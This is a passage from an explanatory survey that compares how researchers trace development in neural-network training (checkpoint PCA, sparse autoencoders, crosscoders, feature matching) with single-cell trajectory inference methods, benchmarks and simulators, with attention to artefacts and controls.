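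MM-PHATE also builds in continuity by linking every unit to itself across epochs, so a connected path on the map is not evidence that training was gradual. Xie and colleagues warn that abrupt restarts may make the maps harder to interpret.

### Tokens as cells

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) treat pieces of text as the cells and **susceptibilities** as the gene activity. Each point is a token y in its context x, and a susceptibility measures how a component C of the network is involved in predicting that token. The components here are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

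To estimate it, the researchers make many small random changes to the weights, with changes that raise the overall loss L less likely. In simplified notation,

χ = −Cov(ΔL_C, ℓ_xy − L),

where ΔL_C is the rise in overall loss from changes to component C, and ℓ_xy is the loss on this token. Suppose three equally likely changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2 units, and raise the token's loss relative to the overall loss by 0, 2 and 4. The covariance is 4/3, so χ is about −1.3. A negative value means that damage to the head hurts this token especially, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. If the token's relative loss fell by 0, 2 and 4 instead, χ would be +1.3, which suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

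The model had 3 million parameters and two layers with eight heads each, so each token had 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues calculated them for 260,000 tokens and drew UMAP plots at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The plots show a long, thin body. At the end of training, 95 percent of the variance lies along its length, and a token's position along it reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or suppress that token.

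Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body became thicker as tokens that complete a repeated pair separated from the others. When "the cat" appears a second time, a model can predict "cat" by copying the word that followed "the" the first time. This ability is called induction, and the picture confirmed earlier studies that had dated it to about the same period by testing the heads directly. The thickening also appears without UMAP, as the second principal component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent.

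It also revealed a new structure, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. The fin consists of spaces and similar tokens that follow other spaces. Tokens farther along the fin tend to follow longer runs, which suggests that the model distinguishes these tokens by how many came before, although nobody has identified the mechanism. The average susceptibilities also change with the length of the run, which supports the finding without relying on the plot.

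The team trained four models with different seeds, and the fin appeared in all of them. In seeds 1 and 2, part of the fin broke away from the body early in training, and in seed 1 it later rejoined. Seeds 3 and 4 showed no such break. The evidence for the fin is therefore stronger than the evidence that it breaks away and rejoins. The fin's prominence may also depend on how the tokenizer handles spaces, and all four models used the same tokenizer.

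### Smooth curves from a random walk

PCA plots of training runs often show smooth curves with a few clear turns. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that random walks also produce such curves. They simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and plotted the path on its principal components.

In so many dimensions, two random steps are almost exactly perpendicular. If each step has length 1, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between the positions at steps s and t is close to |s − t|, whatever the random numbers were. The shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, so every such walk gives nearly the same picture. For a long walk of n steps, the position along component k and that component's share of the variance are

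position ∝ cos(πkt/n) and share = 6/(π²k²).

In a principal component analysis of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains about 61 percent of the variance, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. A large share on the first few components is therefore not evidence that training follows a simple path. This objection applies less to the common path that Mao and colleagues found across many networks, because independent random walks would not share their main directions.

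If x is the first cosine and y the second, then y = 2x² − 1, which is a parabola. The walk starts at one upper end, reaches the bottom halfway through and climbs to the other end. An analyst could conclude that the network approached one solution and then changed course, even though the walk has no structure.

Real training drifts in a direction as well as moving randomly. If the drift is steady, it dominates the first component, while the others still behave like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the training of a linear image classifier and a large residual network, and the spread of variance across components resembled that of a random walk with drift. The same mathematics applies to cells, so if many genes change independently along a developmental path, evenly spaced cells will form the same arch.

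### Checking a turn against a separate loss

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had to rule out this artefact in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their networks had to predict the next output from pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule. During training, the rules came from a fixed list of M rules. A network could memorise the list and work out which rule applied, or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for rules outside the list.

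The team trained networks on M rules, with M from 1 to 32,768, and one network on an unlimited number. They applied PCA to the networks' predictions on 512 sequences at 2,203 checkpoints per run, and marked where ideal memorisation and ideal ridge regression would lie in the plot. For M from 16 to 128, the networks' paths first bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation.

A random walk could also produce a turn, so Carroll and colleagues compared the turns with the networks' loss on sequences from new rules. This loss fell as the networks approached ridge regression and rose as they moved away. The turns coincided with the lowest loss, at about step 2,600 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128, and chance alone would not explain this agreement. Other researchers had already seen the loss fall and rise, but the plot showed that the networks' predictions for a rule in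 the training list also moved towards ridge regression, and that the detour grew with M.

The two plotted components contained only 27.5 percent of the variance, so the plot left out most of the differences between networks. The curves also depended on how the checkpoints were spaced. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave nearly the same curves as the full set, but evenly spaced checkpoints gave quite different ones. PCA counts every checkpoint equally, so an evenly spaced series gives little weight to early training.

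### Controls for cells and checkpoints

Analysts can run the same method on data without the structure they hope to find. For cells, they can shuffle each gene's values between cells, which keeps the gene's distribution but removes its relationship with other genes. If a branch still appears, the method created it. In a similar test, Chari and Pachter placed uniformly random points on a map fitted to real cells, and the points took on a shape like that of the cell data.

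To check whether a turn in a PCA plot of checkpoints is real, analysts can simulate a random walk for comparison or shuffle the order of the displacements between checkpoints. If a weight changes by 3, 2 and −1, for example, the shuffled changes might be −1, 3 and 2. Shuffling keeps the start and end the same but removes any real turn. Analysts can also delete the second half of a run and repeat the PCA. A random walk's turn moves to the middle of what remains, whereas a real turn should stay near the same training step.

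Rerunning UMAP on the same data with different random seeds shows which details of the picture vary by chance. Training new networks from different seeds, or sampling other animals, shows whether the development itself repeats.

Changing the settings can expose further artefacts. When Chari and Pachter compared embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, some cell populations seemed to exist in only one group when UMAP used one number of neighbours, but not when it used another. Wang and colleagues varied this number from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every plot. A pattern that appears in every plot can still come from measurement error, because all the plots use the same measurements.

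The strongest check on a low-dimensional picture is an independent measurement made outside the embedding. Inherited barcodes can test whether cells on two sides of a gap share ancestors, and loss on new data can test whether a network really changed course. Clusters are often a poor check on a UMAP plot because, as Chari and Pachter point out, common software builds both from the same list of neighbours. If that list is wrong, the clusters and the plot can both be wrong and still agree.

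## Can one learned feature be followed from checkpoint to checkpoint?

Features extracted separately from two checkpoints have no shared numbering, whereas weights and neurons keep the same index throughout training. Researchers therefore have to infer a feature's history from similarity, much as biologists infer a cell's history.

The usual tool for extracting features is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations x that a layer produces for one token and computes

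f = TopK(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec f + d,

where b and d are constants. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices until x̂ is close to x, so a few active features have to account for each token's activations. Each entry of f is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. All the columns together form the **dictionary**.

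### Direction, function and descent

Saying that a feature persisted between two checkpoints can mean that the earlier and later features point in nearly the same direction. It can also mean that they have the same function, which is to say that they respond to the same inputs and affect the output in the same way. A third meaning is causal descent, where the later feature exists because training built on the earlier one.

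Any of these can hold without the others. Training could rotate all of a layer's activations and adjust the weights that read them to compensate, which would change every feature's direction without changing the network's output. It could also remove a feature for plural nouns and later build another from different weights, which would have the same function without descending from the first. Or a feature for the word "woman" could grow into one for people in general, which would descend from the original but have a different function.

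### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained separate dictionaries at six checkpoints of a Japanese and English language model, from step 10 to step 988,240. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. For each feature, the team collected up to 50 texts that activated it most strongly. They called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of this text was in that language, and mixed otherwise.

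Early in training, most features were mixed because they responded to apparently random tokens. Single-language features became more common in the middle of training. Mixed features then became more common again, but these often responded to the same meaning in both languages. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting them.

They did not match individual features across checkpoints, so their shares are marginals, which describe each checkpoint separately. The shares would be the same whether English and Japanese features merged into bilingual ones or the network dropped them and built bilingual features from something else.

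*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also uses a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, but it matches features between neighbouring checkpoints. The matching is one-to-one and maximises the total correlation between matched features' activations on the same samples. A match counts only if its correlation is at least 0.5, and a lineage is an unbroken chain of such matches.

A chain of matches from checkpoint to checkpoint can connect features that respond to entirely different inputs. Suppose the features at four successive checkpoints respond to inputs 1–30, 11–40, 21–50 and 31–60 from a set of 10,000. Neighbouring features have a correlation of about 0.67, so each pair counts as a match, but the first and last features share no inputs. The chain could be one feature that gradually changed its function, or a series of different features that happened to overlap.

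One-to-one matching also hides splits. In this invented example, the numbers are cosines between the directions of three early features (P, Q and R) and three later ones (X, Y and Z).

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

P might respond to plural nouns, X to plural nouns for people and Y to plural nouns for objects. The one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity is P–X, Q–Z and R–Y, with a total of 1.90. R seems to have turned into Y if there is no minimum similarity, but with a minimum of 0.7, R seems to have disappeared and Y to be new. Neither result shows that P resembles both X and Y. If the columns were the early features and the rows the later ones, the same matching would hide a merger.

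Listing every pair above 0.7 would reveal the split, and optimal transport could too if it allowed P's mass to grow. But the split may come from the dictionary rather than the network, because a larger dictionary often divides one feature into several even when the network is unchanged.

### One dictionary carried forward

SAE-Track, the method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), avoids matching features between checkpoints. The dictionary for each checkpoint starts from the finished dictionary for the previous one and trains briefly on the new activations. This takes less than a twentieth of the usual number of steps, and each feature keeps the same index.

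They followed 256 features of Pythia-410M. Some kept responding to the same token, others began as noise and came to respond to a coherent group of tokens, and the rest shifted from one meaning to another.

Xu and colleagues justify the method by proving that a small enough learning rate keeps the change in activations at each training step below any chosen limit. But late Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so activations could change by up to 1,000 times that limit between them. The method also gives every feature exactly one predecessor and one successor, regardless of what happened in the network. So when a feature's meaning shifts, it is unclear whether the network repurposed the feature or the dictionary reused an entry that no longer helped.

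One of their measurements does not depend on the chain of dictionaries. They took the 25 tokens, in context, that activated a feature most at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they calculated how similar the network's activations for these tokens were to one another and subtracted the similarity for random tokens. This difference was high from the start for features that respond to a single token and rose gradually for more conceptual ones. Because the measurement starts from features present at the end of training, it misses any that disappeared earlier.

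### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints. It combines the activations that the checkpoints produce for the same token into a single list of feature activations, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from the list. Each feature therefore keeps the same index across checkpoints and has one activation per token, but a separate direction for each checkpoint.

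The version in *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses a loss with two parts. The first is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second is each feature's activation times the length of its decoder direction, summed over all features and checkpoints. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activations at some checkpoint, training can lower the loss by shortening its decoder direction there. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the same effect in models that learn several tasks in turn.

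The length of the direction therefore indicates how strongly a feature is present. For two checkpoints, the **relative decoder norm** is

‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖),

where d₁ and d₂ are the feature's directions at the earlier and later checkpoint. If their lengths are 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 0.75, so the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

Bayazit and colleagues also wanted to know whether the network used a feature. They tested whether models choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are". A feature's indirect effect is the change in

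log p(wrong form) − log p(right form)

after setting the feature to zero. If the right form was four times as likely as the wrong one before and twice as likely afterwards, the effect is ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. The team estimated these effects from gradients, then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all the checkpoints compared. A feature with effects of 0.69, 0.69 and 0 gets scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It would get the same scores if the second effect were −0.69, so the scores do not show whether a feature switched from helping to hurting.

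They chose checkpoints where accuracy on verb agreement or the pattern of activations changed markedly, and added the last one.

| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Each crosscoder covered two or three of these checkpoints and had 16,384 features. In Pythia-1B, the features that mattered early often responded to particular tokens or word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion training tokens, one feature responded to plural nouns for people, and by the end of training there were features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. Features continued to gain and lose importance after accuracy had levelled off. In the multilingual BLOOM-1B, the most important features for different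 languages overlapped more at the end of training than at 55 billion tokens, especially for languages in the Latin script, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features.

The wide gaps between checkpoints make some features' histories hard to interpret. One Pythia-1B feature that responds to "man" has scores of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It seems to lose importance and then regain it, but more than 98 percent of training lies between the last two checkpoints. The feature may have been present but unused at 4 billion tokens, or the crosscoder may have treated two similar features as one.

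A low score early in training can also come from the readout, the network's last step, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B at step 512. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal state whether the subject was singular or plural, but the network's own choice of verb was still at chance. The paper found a similar early gap in Pythia-1B, whose checkpoint at 1 billion tokens comes from about the same step. A feature could therefore exist at that checkpoint but have little effect because the readout does not yet use it.

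### Features that turn and features that split

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 before step 10,000. Some features existed in the untrained network and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

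Around step 1,000, most features rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. An analyst who matched features by cosine similarity would conclude that almost all of them had disappeared and been replaced. The crosscoder tracks each one as the same feature throughout because it defines a feature by the inputs that activate it.

This continuity is partly built in, because the crosscoder combines activations from all the checkpoints. Information from step 143,000 can help decide whether a feature counts as active at step 1,000. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each feature's activity from one checkpoint's activations alone. The classifiers made fewer errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. A long direction is therefore good evidence that the checkpoint contains information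 about the feature's activity, but not that the network uses it.

Sharing one activation across checkpoints causes a different problem when a feature's function changes. If a feature responds to ten kinds of input early in training and only six later, one shared activation can't fit both periods well, so the crosscoder may use two features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each during a separate stretch of training. They also searched for similar directions in dictionaries of different sizes. In each dictionary, almost exactly one of these directions was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. Larger dictionaries divided the same history among more features, so the number of apparent births and deaths depended on dictionary size. They report that such splits are rare and mostly affect frequently active features.

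### Shared and separate dictionaries compared

He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations, using the unembedding matrix, which has one row of readout weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each row corresponds to the same token throughout training, but the features, which are groups of tokens whose rows move together, have to be inferred.

For Pythia-160M, they compared one dictionary shared across 32 checkpoints with a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and with a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint. Each dictionary had 8,192 features.

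| Dictionary | Variation explained | Features active per row |
|---|---|---|
| One for all 32 checkpoints | 78 percent | 204 |
| 32 separate ones | 73 to 82 percent | 925 to 1,150 |
| Final checkpoint only | 79 percent at the final checkpoint | 1,088 |

The shared dictionary fitted nearly as well as the separate ones with about a fifth as many active features, and each feature kept the same number at every checkpoint. The final-checkpoint dictionary failed on early checkpoints, so an analyst using it to look back through training would miss features that existed only early on. The comparison is not entirely even, because the team trained the shared dictionary for 300 passes through the data and the others for 100. The shared dictionary also has as many parameters as the 32 separate ones combined.

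Feature histories can be unreliable even when the dictionary fits well. He et al. classified features by how the length of each feature's direction changed across checkpoints, for example as persistent or early-decaying. In one series of Pythia-160M dictionaries, they raised the penalty for active features from 0.4 to 1.8. The share of early-decaying features fell from 43 to 7 percent, and the share of persistent ones rose from 1 to 83 percent.

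The share of early-decaying features also depended on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the share was 24 percent when the dictionary covered the whole run, but only 0.02 percent when it covered 32 checkpoints from step 256 onward. When the team cut the feature histories from the first dictionary to the same period, the share was still 25 percent, so the difference came from fitting the dictionary without the earliest checkpoints.

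The timing of the main reorganisation was much more stable. In 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries, it fell between steps 512 and about 1,600. The shares of each feature type also differed by at most about one percentage point between dictionaries with the same settings but different seeds. But these shares are again marginals, so two dictionaries could each have 46 percent of their features classified as early-decaying even if those features represent different groups of tokens.

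### The same network, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much dictionaries differ when the network does not change. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the dictionaries' random starting weights.

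They matched the features one-to-one by decoder direction, then again by encoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the two dictionaries shared only 42 percent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30 percent.

An analyst who thought the two Pythia dictionaries came from different checkpoints would conclude that 58 percent of the features had died and that as many new ones had formed. Claimed births and deaths need to be compared with this baseline. For example, if dictionaries from two different checkpoints shared 30 percent of their features, the naive death rate would be 70 percent. But the Pythia dictionaries share only 42 percent of their features even without a change of checkpoint. If dictionary disagreement and real change were independent,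 about 30/42, or 71 percent, of the features would have survived, and only 29 percent would have died.

The baseline has to come from dictionaries with the same settings and the same matching rule. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in dictionaries with more features or more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, with a stricter minimum cosine of 0.9, dictionaries with different seeds shared about 20 percent of their features after training on 200 million activations. Dictionaries of the same size trained repeatedly on a sample of about 12,000 activations shared almost none.

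Starting two dictionaries from the same weights does not guarantee agreement either. In the same study, two such dictionaries were trained on the same data in different orders, and their overlap fell to 30 percent during training. This is a concern for SAE-Track, because some of the similarity between neighbouring dictionaries may come from their shared start and brief training.

Some features are much more reproducible than others. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had a 42 percent chance of a match each time, only about 1 percent would have none. Researchers could therefore limit their claims to features that nearly always recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of dictionaries and unstable if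 it reappears in at most 5 percent. If a feature is stable at one checkpoint and absent from every dictionary at the next, that is much better evidence that the network lost the feature than a single failed match. Features that fail to recur can still be meaningful, since many of the unmatched features in the nine dictionaries had clear interpretations.

Matched features also need a separate test of similarity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching by encoder and matching by decoder can pick the same partner for a feature even when the two features are not very similar, because every other candidate may be worse. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing how the network's output changes when each feature is removed, and reporting how many pairs pass this test of function alongside how many have a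 high cosine similarity, which compares direction.

### Experiments that could show descent

Removing a feature from a checkpoint shows what it does there, but not where it came from. Ge and colleagues found two features that both detect the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", one more accurately than the other. Each was the main contributor to verb agreement at a different point in training. The second to take that role could have developed from the first, or it could have formed separately and then replaced it.

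Changing the training process can provide stronger evidence. He et al. trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Each time they quadrupled that rate, the typical feature peaked in half as many steps, going from 128 to 64 to 32. In these models, the readout's learning rate therefore affects when its features develop, though the team trained each model only once. The experiment does not link individual later features to earlier ones.

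Forked runs could test such a link. In the example of P splitting into X and Y, a researcher could make two copies of an early checkpoint and train both on the same batches. For several hundred steps, one copy would have P removed, and the other would have an unrelated feature of similar strength removed. The researcher would then measure when each copy learns to distinguish plural nouns for people from those for objects. The test would stay fixed throughout, because a new dictionary would bring back the problem of disagreement between seeds. If removing P delayed X and Y but not Z, and removing the unrelated feature delayed none of them, X and Y depended on P.

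A feature can depend on another without having developed from it. For example, induction relies on information about the previous token, so removing previous-token features would probably delay induction features, even though the network doesn't make one out of the other. To test for descent, a researcher could move P instead of removing it. The edit would move only P to an unused direction and make later layers read it there, so that the output hardly changed. If X and Y then formed near the new direction, training probably built them from P's weights, but if they formed near the old one, they probably had another origin. The moved direction would act somewhat like a cell's barcode, although further training could erase it.

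## How are these methods tested when the true trajectory is known?

Researchers can test a method on a simulation, where they can record every state, time and ancestor. They hide this record from the method, then compare the trajectory it infers with the true one. Experiments on real cells reveal only part of the true history. For example, a barcode shows which cells are related, but not the states their ancestors passed through.

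### How simulators make cells

*Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells* (Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that simulates cells one molecule at a time. The user first decides how groups of genes regulate one another. A chain of groups, each switching on the next, produces a single line of development. If the last group shuts down the first, the process becomes a cycle. Two groups that repress each other produce a branch, because whichever becomes more active turns the other off.

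For each gene, dyngen tracks unspliced RNA, spliced RNA and protein. Each possible reaction, such as making or destroying one molecule, has a rate that depends on the cell's current contents. If P is the sum of these rates and r is a random number between 0 and 1, the time until the next reaction is

τ = (1/P) ln(1/r).

For example, if a cell makes molecules at a rate of 3 per hour and destroys them at 1 per hour, P is 4 per hour, so the average wait is 15 minutes. The next reaction has a 3 in 4 chance of making a molecule. The program updates the cell and repeats the calculation. It then imitates sequencing by giving each sampled cell a total count from a real data set and drawing that many molecules at random.

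Every simulated cell has an exact time, but cells develop at different speeds, so the time doesn't determine the stage. To define the true stage, dyngen runs an idealised simulation of each branch and places each cell at the point in that simulation where the gene activity correlates best with its own. The reference order therefore depends partly on similarity in gene activity, as pseudotime does.

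*PROSSTT* (Papadopoulos, Parra and Söding, 2019) starts from the tree instead of the genes. The user can choose the number of branches and the amount of noise. The program generates each gene's average activity along every branch, then draws cells from points on the tree. Splatter, another common simulator, draws cells along curved paths between expression states and copies features of real counts, such as the share of zeros.

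PROSSTT and Splatter simulate each cell separately, so a cell has a true position and branch but no ancestor cell. Their data can test an inferred order but not a coupling between earlier and later cells. dyngen follows each simulated cell through time, so its data can test both.

The simulator can also test RNA velocity, because it records how fast each cell makes and destroys each RNA. Cannoodt and colleagues ran velocyto and scVelo on 42 simulated data sets. For individual genes, the estimated velocities correlated weakly with the true ones, with three quarters of the correlations below about 0.16. Averaged over genes and neighbouring cells, the estimates were much more accurate, and three quarters of their cosines with the true direction were above about 0.6. A user can therefore trust the overall direction more than a claim that a particular gene's expression is rising.

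### The 2019 benchmark

The largest comparison of trajectory methods covered here is by Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*. They ran 45 methods on 110 real and 229 synthetic data sets and converted every result into the same format, a network of branches with each cell at some position on it. They then calculated four scores:

- The topology score compares the shapes of the true and inferred networks, including the lengths of their branches.
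- The branch score measures whether the method put the cells on the right branches.
- The ordering score is the correlation between the true and inferred distances along the network, over pairs of cells.
- The gene score measures whether the same genes appear to change along the trajectory.

The ordering score does not measure direction. Reversing a line of cells leaves every distance between them the same, so a method that swaps the beginning and end of development can still get a perfect score.

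The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary mean. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.78 but a geometric mean of 0.56.

No method was best on every type of trajectory. Slingshot tended to do better on simple shapes. PAGA, which connects clusters that share many neighbouring cells, did better on trees and more complex networks, as did pCreode and RaceID/StemID. Slingshot also tended to find fewer branches, while PAGA, pCreode and a version of Monocle tended to find more. Which methods did better often depended on the score used. Monocle and a tree version of PAGA were better at recovering the topology, and Slingshot was better at ordering cells and assigning them to branches.

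Saelens and colleagues called a result a top result if its overall score was at least 95 percent of the best score for that data set. A single method produced a top result on about 27 percent of the data sets. With a well-chosen set of seven methods, at least one did so on up to 74 percent. But a biologist who runs all seven on a new tissue has to choose among their results without these scores.

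The benchmark was also easier than real use in one respect. Some methods need a starting cell or the number of final states, which the team took from the true trajectory but a biologist may have to guess.

In *scShaper*, Smolander, Junttila and colleagues (2021) reused the 69 data sets with a single line of development. Methods that can output only a line get perfect topology and branch scores on these data automatically, so their overall score is 0.71 even if their ordering and gene scores are both 0.5. Slingshot can also output branches, and it loses points if it does so here.

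The first principal component was one of the three highest-ranked linear methods in the 2019 benchmark. Its success suggests that many of the linear data sets were easy, so a new method's extra complexity is worthwhile only if it beats this baseline.

### Circular tests

A method has an advantage when it shares the simulator's assumptions, as the burst model did in the earlier comparison of Schrödinger bridges. *Reconstructing complex lineage trees from scRNA-seq data using MERLoT* tested a tree-finding method on 2,000 data sets from PROSSTT, a simulator from the same laboratory, and 1,000 from Splatter, another group's simulator, which helped guard against this advantage. But every data set was a tree with one to ten branch points, so the test did not cover cycles or routes that meet.

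Some simulated tests give a method information it would not have for real tissue. *FIERCE* (2026) uses a network of protein interactions to help estimate how immature a cell is. In a test on ten dyngen data sets, it used the exact gene network that had generated the cells. Its competitors, scVelo, Monocle 3 and Slingshot, do not use such a network. Biologists have only an incomplete network for a real tissue, so the test may overstate the method's accuracy.

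In *Trajectory-based differential expression analysis for single-cell sequencing data*, Van den Berge, Roux de Bézieux and colleagues (2020) gave the method GPfates the true pseudotimes because it failed without them, and acknowledged that this gave it an advantage. GPfates still missed the branch in four of ten simulated data sets. Monocle 2 missed it in three and put it in the wrong place in four others, while Slingshot found it in all ten.

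The team's main comparison of methods for finding genes whose expression changes used only the three data sets where every trajectory method had worked. This isolates the gene-finding step, but users also need to know how often the whole analysis fails, and the team reports that separately. The team describes its simulated data as relatively "clean" because the cells were spread almost evenly along each lineage. Real samples often have rare stages and gaps.

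Tests on real data can be circular as well. Saelens and colleagues called a reference order a gold standard if it came from something other than gene expression, such as collection time or physical sorting of the cells, and a silver standard if it came from the expression data, usually through clustering. Smolander and colleagues describe the silver standards as pseudotimes that earlier researchers had produced with trajectory inference. Either way, a method can score well on silver standards by repeating an earlier method's mistakes.

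Scores on the silver-standard and simulated data correlated with scores on the gold-standard data at 0.5 to 0.9. They are therefore useful for choosing between methods, but a small difference in rank may not carry over to real tissue. Even the gold standards can't test the order of cells within a group, because they place the whole group at the same point.

### Scores for marginals, couplings and whole paths

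A method can pass a test on marginals and fail one on couplings, or match every coupling between neighbouring samples and still get the paths wrong. In the earlier example, cells in states A and B on Monday all pass through M on Tuesday before reaching C or D on Wednesday. Suppose the true routes are A–M–C and B–M–D, each with probability one half. A memoryless method would give each of the four possible routes probability one quarter. It would match all three marginals and both one-day couplings exactly but be wrong about which of Monday's cells became C.

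A score for the coupling between Monday and Wednesday would detect this error. So would a score for the law on paths, which compares whole routes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true law from the inferred one is

½ ln(½ / ¼) + ½ ln(½ / ¼) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

whereas a correct law would score 0. In the reverse direction the divergence is infinite, because the method gives a positive probability to routes that never occur, such as A–M–D.

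Real paths are continuous, so nobody can list them all. Wang, Nepote and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Entropy Estimation in Function Space*, estimate the divergence with flow matching. They mix each complete path with random noise and train a neural network to turn noise into paths from either of two sets, for example the true paths and a method's paths. The divergence is then

KL(A‖B) = ∫₀¹ [t/(1 − t)] E‖v_A − v_B‖² dt.

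Here t is the share of the path in the mixture, not developmental time. The velocities v_A and v_B are the directions in which the network would move the same mixture to reach each set, and E is the average over mixtures made from paths in set A. If the two sets have the same distribution, the velocities are equal and the divergence is zero. In test cases where the team could calculate the divergence exactly, the estimates were close to the exact values.

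One study compared six trajectory methods on three simulated systems. In one system, Petal, the paths split and merge. Two of the methods were TIGON, which models paths without noise, and MSBM, a Schrödinger bridge method. Three quarters of the way through, they were about equally close to the true distribution at that time, with transport distances of 0.155 for TIGON and 0.160 for MSBM. But the divergence from the true paths was 96 for TIGON and 10 for MSBM. New paths simulated from the true process had a divergence of 0.08, so even MSBM was far from correct.

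Wang and colleagues also ranked the methods on Petal by combining five marginal scores across all time points. A method called SBIRR ranked above fresh samples from the true process, so the ranking can't reliably show which method has the right dynamics.

The results for real cells are weaker because the true paths are unknown. The team used paths that SBIRR inferred from all the snapshots as the reference, so the score measures agreement with SBIRR. On human embryonic stem cells, TIGON had the best marginal scores at the first withheld time, but the path score penalised it for producing smooth paths, because the reference paths contain the noise that SBIRR assumes. In theory, the divergence between smooth and noisy paths is infinite, so a finite score for TIGON also reflects the limits of the estimator.

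The ranking also depends on the direction of the divergence. In all four real data sets, a method called MFL was best in the forward direction, which mainly penalises a method for missing paths in the reference. But many of MFL's paths extended far beyond the data. MSBM was best in the reverse direction, which penalises such extra paths. Reporting both directions avoids rewarding a method for covering every possibility.

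### A network whose training has an exact solution

Some simple networks have training equations that can be solved by hand, which gives the exact time at which each ability develops. One example is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the task divides into separate **modes**, each linking one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output with a strength s. If the weights also start out aligned with these patterns, each mode trains independently.

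Let p and q be a mode's weights in the first and second layers. The network's current strength for that mode is a = pq, and its loss is ½(s − pq)². When the training steps are very small, gradient descent follows

T dp/dt = q(s − pq) and T dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where the time constant T depends on the learning rate. If p and q start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

T da/dt = 2a(s − a).

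The strength grows slowly at first because a is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If it starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/T)].

The mode is half learned when a = s/2, which happens at

t = (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If modes of strength 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, the stronger mode is half learned first, after (1/8) ln 3,999 ≈ 1.04 time constants, compared with (1/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45 for the weaker one.

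Suppose a researcher has checkpoints only at times 0 and 5. At time 0, both modes are below 1 percent of their final strength. At time 5, the strong mode is complete and the weak one is at 96 percent. If a mode counts as learned once it reaches 50 percent, both first appear as learned at time 5, and their order is lost. Linear interpolation between the checkpoints gives half-learning times of 2.5 and 2.6, a gap of 0.1 time constants when the true gap is 2.4. Another checkpoint at time 2 would reveal the order, because the strong mode is then more than 99.9 percent complete and the weak one is at 5 percent.

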